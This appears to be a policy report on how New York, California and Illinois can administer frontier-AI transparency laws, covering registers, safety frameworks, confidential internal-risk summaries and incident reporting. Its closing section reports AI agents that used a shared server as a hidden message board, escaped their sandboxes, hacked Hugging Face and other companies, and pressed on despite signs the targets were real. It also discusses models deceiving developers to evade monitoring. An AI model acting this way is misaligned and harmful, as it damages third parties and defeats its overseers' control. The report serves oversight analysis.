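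Bank regulators ask these kinds of questions. The act does not specifically require the names of the company's frontier models, the amount of computation used to train them, or the company's revenue, all facts that determine whether the law applies. But the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", so DIGIT could ask for these facts on its form. That would be an easy way to get information that California's Department of Technology can't collect through its public comment form.

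A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any charges it owes. The same daily penalty applies if it fails to correct false information. DIGIT can impose these penalties itself, but only after giving notice and holding a hearing. A developer that stayed off the register for all of 2027 would owe $365,000 in penalties, or 0.07% of revenue for the smallest company covered. That is too small to deter a company with a strong reason to stay off the register.

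The reported $1 million fines apply to other duties. The Attorney General may seek up to $1 million for a first violation, and up to $3 million for each later one, when a large developer breaks the act's main requirements. These violations include failing to "publish or transmit a compliant document". The Attorney General could perhaps argue that a disclosure statement is such a document, which would make staying off the register much more expensive. No court has had the chance to decide this.

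The register is mainly useful for spotting missing documents. If a company sent no internal-use summary in April, Cal OES staff in California, which has no register, would first have to work out whether the law covers the company. In New York, DIGIT can compare the summaries it has received with its list of registered companies and call any of its three contacts at a company that is late. Because the list is public, researchers who estimate how much computation companies use could also point out companies missing from it.

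The register will be incomplete because companies decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and any that wrongly decide it doesn't won't appear on it. It also omits smaller frontier developers, which must still produce transparency reports and incident reports. DIGIT will have no register of these developers, which puts it in the same position as Cal OES.

### Rules that DFS can write

The final version of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), authorises DIGIT to adopt regulations "as needed" and sets no deadline. The law can take effect without them because the act itself sets out developers' main duties. By opening the portal, DFS has begun to use its power to decide the form of the disclosure statement. The timetable Spangler reported in September put registration in November and enforcement in January and gave no date for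 regulations.

The act leaves several questions for the office to settle:

| Question | What the act says | How New York could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| How to divide the costs | Large developers pay "in pro rata shares" | A regulation or a billing policy |
| Which federal reporting rules can replace the state's | Developers may follow a designated federal rule that is at least as strict, but must copy reports to DIGIT | A regulation only |
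| Whether developers must send in their frameworks | They must publish them | A regulation |
| What developers must tell the state after an incident | They may amend their first report | A regulation |
| How often developers send internal-use summaries | Every three months, unless DIGIT agrees to another reasonable schedule | Agreement with each company |
| What a "large frontier model" is | The clause on late-filing penalties uses the term, which the act never defines | A regulation or a court ruling |

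A rule on follow-up after an incident would probably help most. The first report can be a few sentences long, and developers choose whether to add to it, so without such a rule DIGIT may have to rely on the company's goodwill to learn what happened. Requiring companies to submit their frameworks would add little if DIGIT received the same text that is public online. Requiring the unredacted version would be much more useful, but the act doesn't say whether the office can do so.

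New York normally gives the public 60 days to comment on a proposed regulation, so a rule first proposed in December 2026 could not become final before the law takes effect. DFS could adopt an emergency rule, but it would lapse within months unless the department renewed it. Asrow told legislators that DFS introduced its regulations for "buy now, pay later" loans, which a 2025 law required, in February 2026. For rules on frontier AI, DFS would need staff who can answer detailed objections from companies that know the technology far better than the state does. If the staff is small, answering those objections would leave them less time to read reports.

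### Illinois

IEMA-OHS, which administers Illinois's law (SB 315), is an emergency agency like Cal OES. Its duties are more like DIGIT's, however, because it must register large developers from 1 January 2027 and can charge them fees.

It is unclear how much money or how many staff IEMA-OHS has for this work. Governor Pritzker signed the law in July 2026, after the state's fiscal year had begun on 1 July. Unless that year's budget already included money for the law, or legislators add some, the agency will have to start with existing staff, as Cal OES did. The next regular budget begins in July 2027, six months after the law takes effect. Fees could fill the gap, but the agency would first need to set up a way to charge them.

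Illinois can economise in some ways. Its registration requirements resemble New York's, so IEMA-OHS could borrow from DIGIT's form. The Attorney General reviews the same incident reports, which gives the state a second group of reviewers. The outside audits that start in 2028 will cover work that state staff would otherwise have to do or that would not be done, but the agency will still need someone who can tell a thorough audit report from a superficial one.

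The agency's first annual report is not due until 1 January 2029, two years after developers start registering. Until then, the published list of developers will be one of the few things outsiders can check. If the list omits a company on New York's register, that would be an early sign of trouble, because the two laws use the same thresholds and cover largely the same companies.

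## Reading the published safety frameworks and transparency reports

Officials can use a register to identify which companies must publish a safety framework. Someone then has to read what the companies publish, and none of the three states appears to have assigned anyone to do so.

California's SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports, but not their frameworks or transparency reports. The Attorney General can sue a company that breaks its framework, but has no duty to look for breaches. In New York and Illinois, too, the duty to review applies to incident reports.

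Officials who read a framework do so by choice. The most likely readers in California are the Department of Justice's SB 53 staff, who can't bring a case over a broken commitment without knowing what the company committed to. Cal OES staff also have a reason to read one, since a confidential summary of internal risk is hard to understand without the framework. But the yearly reports that SB 53 requires cover incidents and whistleblower cases, so an agency that never read a framework would not have to disclose that.

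A thorough review would have five steps:

1. Find the framework and the transparency reports, confirm that they are current, and save dated copies.
2. Check the framework against the ten topics in the statute.
3. Pick out the commitments that someone could test.
4. Compare those commitments with the transparency report for each new model, and with what the company then did.
5. Record later changes and the company's reasons for them.

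### A worked example

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, introduced on 28 May 2026, is about 20 pages long (OpenAI, 2026). It is both the company's framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI.

SB 53 had applied since 1 January, so a reviewer would first want to know which document served as OpenAI's framework for the first five months. It was most likely the Preparedness Framework, an older voluntary policy that remains in use. OpenAI says the two documents together set out its practices, but it names only the newer one as its framework under California law. Anthropic made a similar split. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that the company's Frontier Compliance Framework answers the legal requirement, while its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy stays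 voluntary. A company must comply with its statutory framework, so it matters which of the two documents contains a given promise.

The second step is a matter of matching OpenAI's text to the statute's list.

| Topic in SB 53 | What OpenAI's framework contains |
|---|---|
| Standards and best practices | A short passage naming ISO 42001, the US government's NIST risk framework and industry practice |
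| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and loss of control |
| Mitigations | General methods such as monitoring and expert advice, not matched to tiers |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | A company judgement, with a documented justification |
| Use of third parties | Optional |
| Updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report | A yearly assessment and a changelog; the tests for updating a model's report mostly concern EU law |
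| Security of unreleased model weights | Encryption, access controls, staff screening and outside testing |
| Critical safety incidents | Steps for detection, investigation and reporting |
| Internal governance | The responsible companies and boards, with a pointer to the Preparedness Framework for detail |
| Risk from internal use | No section of its own; internal models covered "in some cases" |

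An official checking OpenAI's framework against SB 53's requirements could tick off nearly all of them. The last is doubtful, because SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, and OpenAI applies its processes to internal models only sometimes, for the risk that a model gets around oversight. The Attorney General's lawyers would have to decide whether that meets the requirement.

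### Three kinds of commitment

OpenAI promises that changes and justifications for material updates to the framework will be "documented in a changelog and published within 30 days of the update". An outsider could detect a breach by keeping dated copies of the framework and looking for the changelog a month after the text changes. The promise largely restates SB 53, which already requires a justification within 30 days, but it adds a list of changes.

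OpenAI also commits to assessing the framework at least once every 12 months, which makes the first assessment due by 1 January 2027. But it doesn't promise to publish the assessment, so only someone with access to the company's records could tell whether it took place.

Section 2.5 says that OpenAI "implements appropriate safety mitigations", a commitment too vague to test because almost any set of safeguards would satisfy it. The section also makes a promise that sounds firmer, that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough further mitigation. But the framework gives no measure of an acceptable level, and whether a model has crossed a threshold is partly a "holistic judgment". A reviewer could think that judgement poor and still be unable to show that OpenAI had broken this promise. The passage on outside experts requires nothing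 of OpenAI, because it says only that the company "may solicit" their input.

OpenAI has reserved the right to rewrite other parts. Except where they concern AI self-improvement, the loss-of-control tiers "remain exploratory and may evolve substantially". OpenAI attaches a similar warning to harmful manipulation, for which it has no tiers. The loss-of-control warning matters more to California, because the state's definition of catastrophic risk names a model evading human control as one of three dangers and doesn't mention manipulation. The warning is probably an honest description of an immature science. Even so, an official who used the top tier as a standard in December might find a different one in March, and OpenAI would have done nothing wrong if it had explained the change on time.

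A more serious weakness is that the framework does not specify what OpenAI must do when a model reaches a tier, even the top cyber tier, where a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems on its own. OpenAI's older voluntary policy was firmer, committing the company to halt further development at the policy's critical thresholds, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It is doubtful that California could enforce that commitment, because OpenAI has named a different document as its statutory framework.

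### Comparing promises with conduct

A transparency report should let a reviewer see how the framework was applied to one model. For an OpenAI model, the reviewer would look for the model's tier in each risk category, the reasons for accepting the remaining risk, and the role of outside evaluators.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on independent assessment of AI companies, found that system cards frequently mention third-party evaluators only in general terms and contain little about their methods. SB 53 requires a summary of "the extent to which" third parties took part, and a single sentence might satisfy that requirement.

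Missing documents are much easier to detect. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. Anyone could check that online. Finding out whether a company ran a test it describes, and did so properly, requires access to records or staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by many governments, attributes the shortage of outside compliance checks partly to scarce public information and the absence of standardised audits.

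### What redaction hides

Redaction removes the details that make comparison possible. If a company removes the score at which it considers a model dangerous, readers can't tell whether the result in the transparency report was above or below it. If it removes the list of tests, nobody outside the company will notice when it skips one. The company has to describe what it removed and why, but a note such as "details of biological evaluations" wouldn't show whether the missing text was a firm commitment or an aspiration. Readers comparing two versions also couldn't see a change inside a redacted passage.

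Many of the laws and codes that CSIS compared let developers redact the safety documents they publish. OpenAI's framework doesn't mention any redactions, possibly because its language is so general. A company that writes "appropriate security mitigations" reveals no secrets, so it has nothing to redact and no duty to explain redactions or retain the full text. This makes vague wording an easier way to keep information private. If officials press companies for more detail, companies will probably redact more. That would often be an improvement, because the Attorney General could at least try to obtain the retained text in a lawsuit.

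### Keeping track of changes

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how much companies leave out when they describe revisions to their safety frameworks. It covers the twelve developers that published frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions and counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible person, strength, disclosure or consequence. For 64% of material changes, the company either omitted the change from its account or mentioned the subject without saying how the commitment had changed. Counting only complete omissions, the figure is 30%.

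Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Most of these documents are standing policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, so the figures are better evidence of company habits than of compliance with SB 53, though the same companies now write the statutory frameworks.

SB 53 may not change the habit much. It requires companies to justify material modifications, but it doesn't define "material" or require a list of what changed. A company could publish a sensible explanation for modernising its framework without mentioning that it had dropped a testing commitment. Zhu argues that the law should also require the list.

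Checking independently what changed in a document requires the old text, which companies don't always leave online. Anthropic's compliance framework includes an itemised changelog for four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that the three earlier texts were no longer on the company's portal, so readers had no way to check the changelog. Across the industry, companies also replaced nine files with altered text at the same web address or under the same version label. An agency can guard against this by saving a copy of each document on the day it appears, which takes a few minutes but can't be done afterwards.

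Software can flag changes to these documents, but a person still has to review them. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that monitors company terms and policies, recorded a change to OpenAI's framework page in September and judged it to be only formatting and editing. ConductAtlas' *Artifact of a Superseded Extractor* (2026) explains that the service withdrew another alert from the same month after discovering that its software had mistaken other page elements for part of the document. OpenAI's framework also contains a typo, "27/7/365" incident response, and correcting it would trigger an alert that officials would not need to spend time on.

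### How researchers have scored the frameworks

SaferAI, a research nonprofit, has produced the most detailed scoring of company frameworks. Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 companies against 65 criteria, which they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing the process. Scores on each criterion range from 0%, for a company that doesn't mention the practice, to 100%, for one that describes an exemplary version of it.

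Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The scores are low partly because the benchmark is deliberately demanding. A more useful comparison is 54%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice any of the twelve had on each criterion. Most companies did reasonably well at describing how they decide whether to release a model, but none committed to letting outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

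Two features of the study limit what a state office could take from it. The study scored Anthropic's voluntary policy instead of its compliance framework because the voluntary policy was more comprehensive, so the framework, which binds Anthropic in California, might well have scored lower. It also scored whether a commitment was present, not whether it was any good, so a company could earn high marks for defining a danger threshold that was far too high.

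It is hard to tell how consistent the scoring was, because the study appears to include no measure of how closely two people scoring separately would have agreed. One researcher scored three of the four areas, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything until few disagreements remained. Comparison with other scorecards suggests that scores depend heavily on the choice of evidence. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas another project, AI Lab Watch, gave them 5% and 20%. AI Lab Watch counted a wider range of safety work, while SaferAI looked only at the text of the frameworks. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third.

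Zhu reports agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Repeated codings reached 0.92 to 0.94 on whether a change was material, but only 0.76 to 0.80 on the harder question of whether the company had announced it. These figures measure consistency rather than accuracy, because every coder was a run of the same AI model and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. When Zhu reviewed 244 of the more doubtful entries and a sample of others, 56 judgements about announcements changed.

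The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a broader scorecard, reports that five leading companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but concludes that the frameworks "have weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

### How long a review takes

None of these researchers reported their hours, but the size of their work allows a rough estimate. SaferAI wrote more than 100,000 words of reasoning, or about 8,300 per company. A fast writer might manage 500 such words an hour, which would take about 17 hours per company. Allowing 15 minutes for each of the 65 criteria gives about 16 hours.

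| Work on one company in one year | Hours | Basis | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and save documents; check the ten topics | 5 | Assumption | Any careful analyst |
| Assess commitments, with quotations and reasons | 16 | 65 criteria at 15 minutes | Policy analyst with some training |
| Second opinions | 11 | Two readers at 5 minutes per criterion | Colleagues who know the other frameworks |
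| Trace changes through three revisions | 15 | 60 commitments at 5 minutes, three times | Analyst with comparison software |
| Compare with three transparency reports | 90 | 30 hours each, as assumed earlier | Someone who has run model evaluations |
| **Total** | **137** | | |

Reading six companies' frameworks and transparency reports would take 822 hours, close to the 840 assumed earlier, or about 23% of the time of two full-time staff. The transparency reports account for two-thirds of the total. They also require the scarcest skill, because a reviewer has to judge whether the company tried hard enough to draw out a model's dangerous abilities before reporting that it had found none. The frameworks would take 47 hours per company, and much of that work requires patience more than technical training.

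AI models could shorten the clerical parts. Zhu used one of Anthropic's Claude models for the first pass, then checked the quotations against the original texts. An agency that did the same would have to consider whether to use a developer's model to review that developer's own promises, and should at least run a competitor's model alongside it.

Capacity is therefore not the main obstacle to reading the frameworks. A small office could read them well and still be unable to act on much of their content, because the companies decide how specific their commitments are.

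### Should companies write their own standards?

The case for letting them do so rests on how quickly the technology changes and on who understands it. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, argues that the law should make safety practices visible without locking in technical approaches that may soon be out of date. If a legislature had prescribed a list of tests in 2023, they would be the wrong ones by now. Anthropic also argued in its announcement that the law stops companies from quietly abandoning commitments later, but Zhu's findings make that claim harder to accept.

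*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that even if the state could verify every commitment, nothing in SB 53 requires the commitments to be sufficient, and a company could in effect write that it does almost nothing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that AI companies write the commitments, define the risks and choose the criteria. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, in ways some observers considered a weakening, no outside body could object or demand a justification. SB 53 now requires companies to justify changes to the frameworks it mandates, but no official can reject a justification.

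Enforcement may make the frameworks vaguer. A company can get into trouble only for commitments it has put in writing, so its lawyers have a reason to write fewer and looser ones. OpenAI's legal department is in charge of the process for updating its framework, which is sensible for a legal document but gives people trained to limit the company's liability a large say in how much it promises.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert report behind SB 53, recommended that transparency requirements rest on clear standards developed by policymakers, with independent ways to verify what companies claim. The California Legislature found a need for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law it passed standardises the topics and leaves the content to each developer. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer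 Protection (2025) called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

The Carnegie report on implementation by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, published in November 2026, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The report recommends that government verify what companies claim. For that, a framework needs at least enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the company followed it, and much of OpenAI's section on mitigations is not that detailed.

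SaferAI's scores suggest that a state could reasonably ask for more on governance than on risk analysis. On analysing and evaluating risk, the best practices of all twelve companies combined reach only 39% of the benchmark, which supports the argument that the science is too young for fixed rules. On governance they reach 75%, against a median of 20%. Some companies already name a responsible executive, have a formal risk committee or rehearse emergencies, but most haven't written such things down. A state could require every framework to specify who decides, what happens when a model crosses a threshold and when the public will be told, without setting any thresholds itself.

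California would probably need a new statute to require this, though officials could publish a voluntary template sooner. New York's act may already be enough, because it calls for a description "in detail". A DIGIT regulation could state that "as appropriate" does not meet that requirement. A company is likely to keep one framework for all three states, so the state that reads it most strictly would improve it for the other two.

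## Reviewing confidential summaries of risk from internal use

Developers publish transparency reports only for models they release, and a company's strongest model may be unreleased. Staff can use a new model in their research for months before customers get it, or the company may never sell it. Under SB 53, giving a model to an outside party mainly for evaluation also isn't deployment, so a model that outside testers have examined may still have no public report.

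Anthropic's recent progress looks different when its unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's rate of improvement had barely changed, apart from one jump. Including the newest internal models raised the estimated rate from about 1.7 times the old pace to about 1.9. Unreleased models can also do harm outside the company that develops them. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

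### What the law requires

California requires large developers to submit "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

The word "any" weakens this duty, because the clause covers assessments the company has made but doesn't require it to make one. That obligation comes from the company's own framework, which must describe how it handles internal risk, so a company with a minimal framework could have little to summarize. The legal definition of catastrophic risk narrows the duty further. It doesn't list AI that speeds up AI research as a danger, so a company could leave the subject out unless its assessment linked it to weapons, serious crimes or loss of control.

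The statute sets no format, length or standard of evidence for a summary. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page that links to the submission portal, quotes the clause but provides no template. The redaction rules apply only to documents that a developer publishes, so a company can leave something out of a summary without marking the gap, and those rules don't require it to keep the full assessment for five years.

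SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers these summaries, since it isn't limited to public statements. But only the Attorney General can sue, and the Attorney General might never see a misleading summary because SB 53 doesn't provide for Cal OES to pass summaries on. The Attorney General's staff could argue that they have the "specific need to know" required for access, but the statute doesn't settle the point. An employee who assesses these risks could also report a misleading summary to the Attorney General, with legal protection against retaliation.

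New York's version, in the State Senate's *S. 8828*, is a little stronger because DIGIT, like the agency in Illinois, must agree to any alternative schedule. Officials could use this to bargain, for example by accepting two summaries a year from a company that promised fuller ones.

### What a reader can do with a summary

The simplest check is whether the summary arrived, although Cal OES has no register of developers to check against. Comparing a summary with the previous one is more useful, because it can show that a model has gained an ability, that the company no longer mentions a test, or that "no evidence" of a danger has become "limited evidence". Officials can also compare the summary with the company's public documents. If the latest transparency report put a new model in a higher cyber risk tier while the summary described internal cyber risk as unchanged, an official would have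 good reason to call the company.

SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to demand that a company answer its questions or hand over the underlying assessment. California's general law lets heads of state departments issue subpoenas in investigations, but it is uncertain whether the director of Cal OES could use that power here. New York's act requires registered developers to name a contact "responsible for receiving inquiries" from the state, but it doesn't say that the contact must reply. Asking is still worthwhile because the ban on false statements would cover any answer.

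None of these checks can establish whether the company's conclusion is correct. For that, a reader needs the evidence behind it.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, had much better access to one company's evidence than Cal OES can expect. From 12 August to 29 October 2026 it investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. As part of that work, it reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which it read in both public and private versions. The report isn't an SB 53 summary, and what Anthropic has sent Cal OES is confidential. But the report deals with similar questions, so it gives some idea of what a shorter account can leave out of a company's full analysis.

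Anthropic's public version described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

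The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for dramatic acceleration at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much to the research, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI must also be a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently. On 10 November it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

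METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but it also thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. A one-line summary stating that the risk was low would have been accurate, but a Cal OES official reading it would not have learned that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold.

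METR itself estimated that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Some team members disagreed, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main measurement was an index combining many benchmark scores, which had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

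According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work, which addressed one question at one company, took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is about 1,100 hours, or 30% of the yearly working time of Cal OES's two funded staff.

| | METR at Anthropic | Cal OES under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
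| Company's own analysis | Private version of the risk report | A summary, as long or short as the company likes |
| Data on unreleased models | Benchmark scores, training metrics, computing use | Whatever the company includes |
| Staff | About 15 interviews | No right to interview anyone |
| Use of the models themselves | None | None |
| Refusals | Anthropic could decline individual requests | The company can decline any question |
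| Time | About 1,100 hours | 20 hours per summary, in the middle estimate above |
| Publication | Conclusions, with important redactions described | Nothing required |

METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. It needed Anthropic's consent both for access and for what it published. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The redacted material includes its reasons for thinking that AI is behind the continuing speed-up. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

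### What a reader without the data should ask

Lighter reviews can still be useful if the document is detailed enough. METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Part of the problem was a staff survey on the use of AI models, in which the sample was too small and the questions were too imprecise. An official with training in research methods could make the same criticism, but only if the company described its survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, which Anthropic only summarised. METR had seen some of that evidence through other work with the company.

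Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's full internal August report and called their review relatively lightweight. A Cal OES official with a two-page summary has less information than METR had even in that review.

The official's best option is to ask for the few facts most likely to change the reading of a summary. The Anthropic case suggests four questions:

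- What is the strongest model your staff now use, and when did most of them get it?
- Which models did you include in the assessment? Adding the newest internal models moved one estimate for Anthropic from 1.7 to 1.9.
- What range of results do other reasonable methods give?
- Does a fuller version of this assessment exist, and what did you leave out of the summary?

A company could answer all four questions in a page. Cal OES could add them to the submission form as optional questions without a new law, and a company that regularly left them blank would at least draw attention.

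Summaries may also need to be more frequent. METR's main estimate implies that the past year contained about two years of progress at the earlier pace. If so, a summary sent every three months now covers about as much change as one sent every six months used to. California officials can't require more frequent summaries, and a company can choose a slower schedule as long as it is "reasonable".

### The effects of confidentiality

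The Legislature said it kept these documents confidential because they might contain information that could threaten public safety if disclosed. That concern is sensible when a document may describe what a model can do for an attacker. But Assembly committee staff listed the bill's late switch from public assessments to confidential summaries among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

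Confidentiality probably encourages candour. Anthropic was franker about the factor of two in the private version of its August report. The company said it redacted METR's work to remove information that could help other developers speed up. That reason applies much less to a state office that builds no models and must keep summaries secret, so companies could safely tell Cal OES more than they tell the public. However, a small office holding the secrets of several AI companies would be an attractive target for spies, which gives companies a legitimate reason to send little.

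Confidentiality prevents outside readers from analysing the summaries. The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, used the findings to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Overall progress depends on both better methods and more computing power for training. She reasoned that if computing power grew at its usual rate, methods would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. Discovering better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. She raised her estimate to perhaps ten because each further improvement is harder to find, and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its own threshold already.

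Her model is simple and could be wrong, but its assumptions are public, so anyone can challenge them. Others can dispute METR's estimate by pointing out that it falls to 1.4 when the index includes models from all developers. Mowshowitz went further and backed a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. This scrutiny cost the government nothing. The confidential summaries sent to Cal OES will get none of it, although an office with two funded positions needs outside help more than most.

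Officials can't easily show the summaries to trusted outsiders, because SB 53 limits access to "personnel" who need the information. METR is one obvious candidate, since it describes itself as part of the California Cybersecurity Task Force, but Cal OES would probably have to give its staff a formal role before showing them a summary.

State agencies could publish some information about the summaries without revealing secrets. METR's agreement with Anthropic let it disclose whether there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, even when it couldn't reveal what was redacted. Cal OES could similarly publish how many summaries it received, how many came late, how many questions it asked and how often companies declined to answer. New York has a more natural place for this in DIGIT's yearly report. From January 2028, the report must include any information the office considers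 relevant to the safety of frontier models, so it could describe trends across the summaries without naming companies.

After an outside disclosure such as METR's, legislators could check whether Cal OES is reading the summaries it receives. They could ask when its staff first learned that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, whether they learned it from a summary or from the news, and what they did next.

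## Receiving and acting on incident reports

Critical safety incident reports are more likely than any other document Cal OES receives to need a response within hours. But the law defines an incident so narrowly that it apparently excluded the most alarming AI incidents of 2026, in which agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems.

### What developers must report

SB 53 has a closed list of four kinds of critical safety incident:

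1. Someone accesses, modifies or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

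*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* summarises New York's list, which has the same four entries. Only the last can apply when nobody has been harmed. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft until someone had been killed or injured.

Late amendments narrowed the bill by confining some of the categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A press release from Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report. The enacted text covers either of those only if the consequences are serious enough.

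California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, while New York gives them 72 hours, which can start once they reasonably believe one has occurred. In New York, a developer that makes a 24-hour emergency alert to the police must still report to DIGIT within the 72 hours. California's law is less clear because it makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour one, so a company could argue that its call to the police replaces the report to Cal OES.

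### How AI agents entered outside systems

In May 2026 OpenAI was training research models that it did not intend to release. In many of the training environments, it gave the agents (copies of a model that use software tools to work on a task) no internet access and no way to communicate. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note for others on a shared internal server on 12 May, and agents came to use the server as an improvised message board. On 26 May an agent reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the later trouble did not know how significant the activity was.

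Heavy agent activity brought the server down on 4 July. OpenAI had rebuilt it by 8 July, when agents regained internet access. The company had restarted a very hard test of whether models can exploit software flaws, without the safeguards it puts on released products. Agents that were stuck looked for answers on other companies' systems. From 10 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Around 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Many agents had found the correct answer days earlier. Their written reasoning shows that they carried on because they wrongly expected the test to check how they had got it.

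Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without OpenAI's help. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and staff linked it to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement. It also quarantined the model, delayed its most advanced training runs and hired the security firm CrowdStrike. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the agents' behaviour but agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the warning signs in May.

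OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began the review on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day, after examining 141,006 test runs. All three happened during hacking exercises in an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic had told its model, Claude, that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

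| Model | What happened | What the model did on signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials from a real company and gained access to several hundred rows of its data | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software, which 15 real systems ran, and used credentials from one of them to get into a security company | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
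| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

The earliest of these incidents dates to April. Anthropic began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account three days later. The two organisations it could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions.

Other cases followed. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Meta also disclosed an incident. In early September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which had not been public until then.

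### Why the law did not cover them

None of these accounts mentions a death or injury, so the first and third entries on the list don't apply. The second entry seems to require harm to 50 people or $1 billion in damage, and none of the incidents came close to either.

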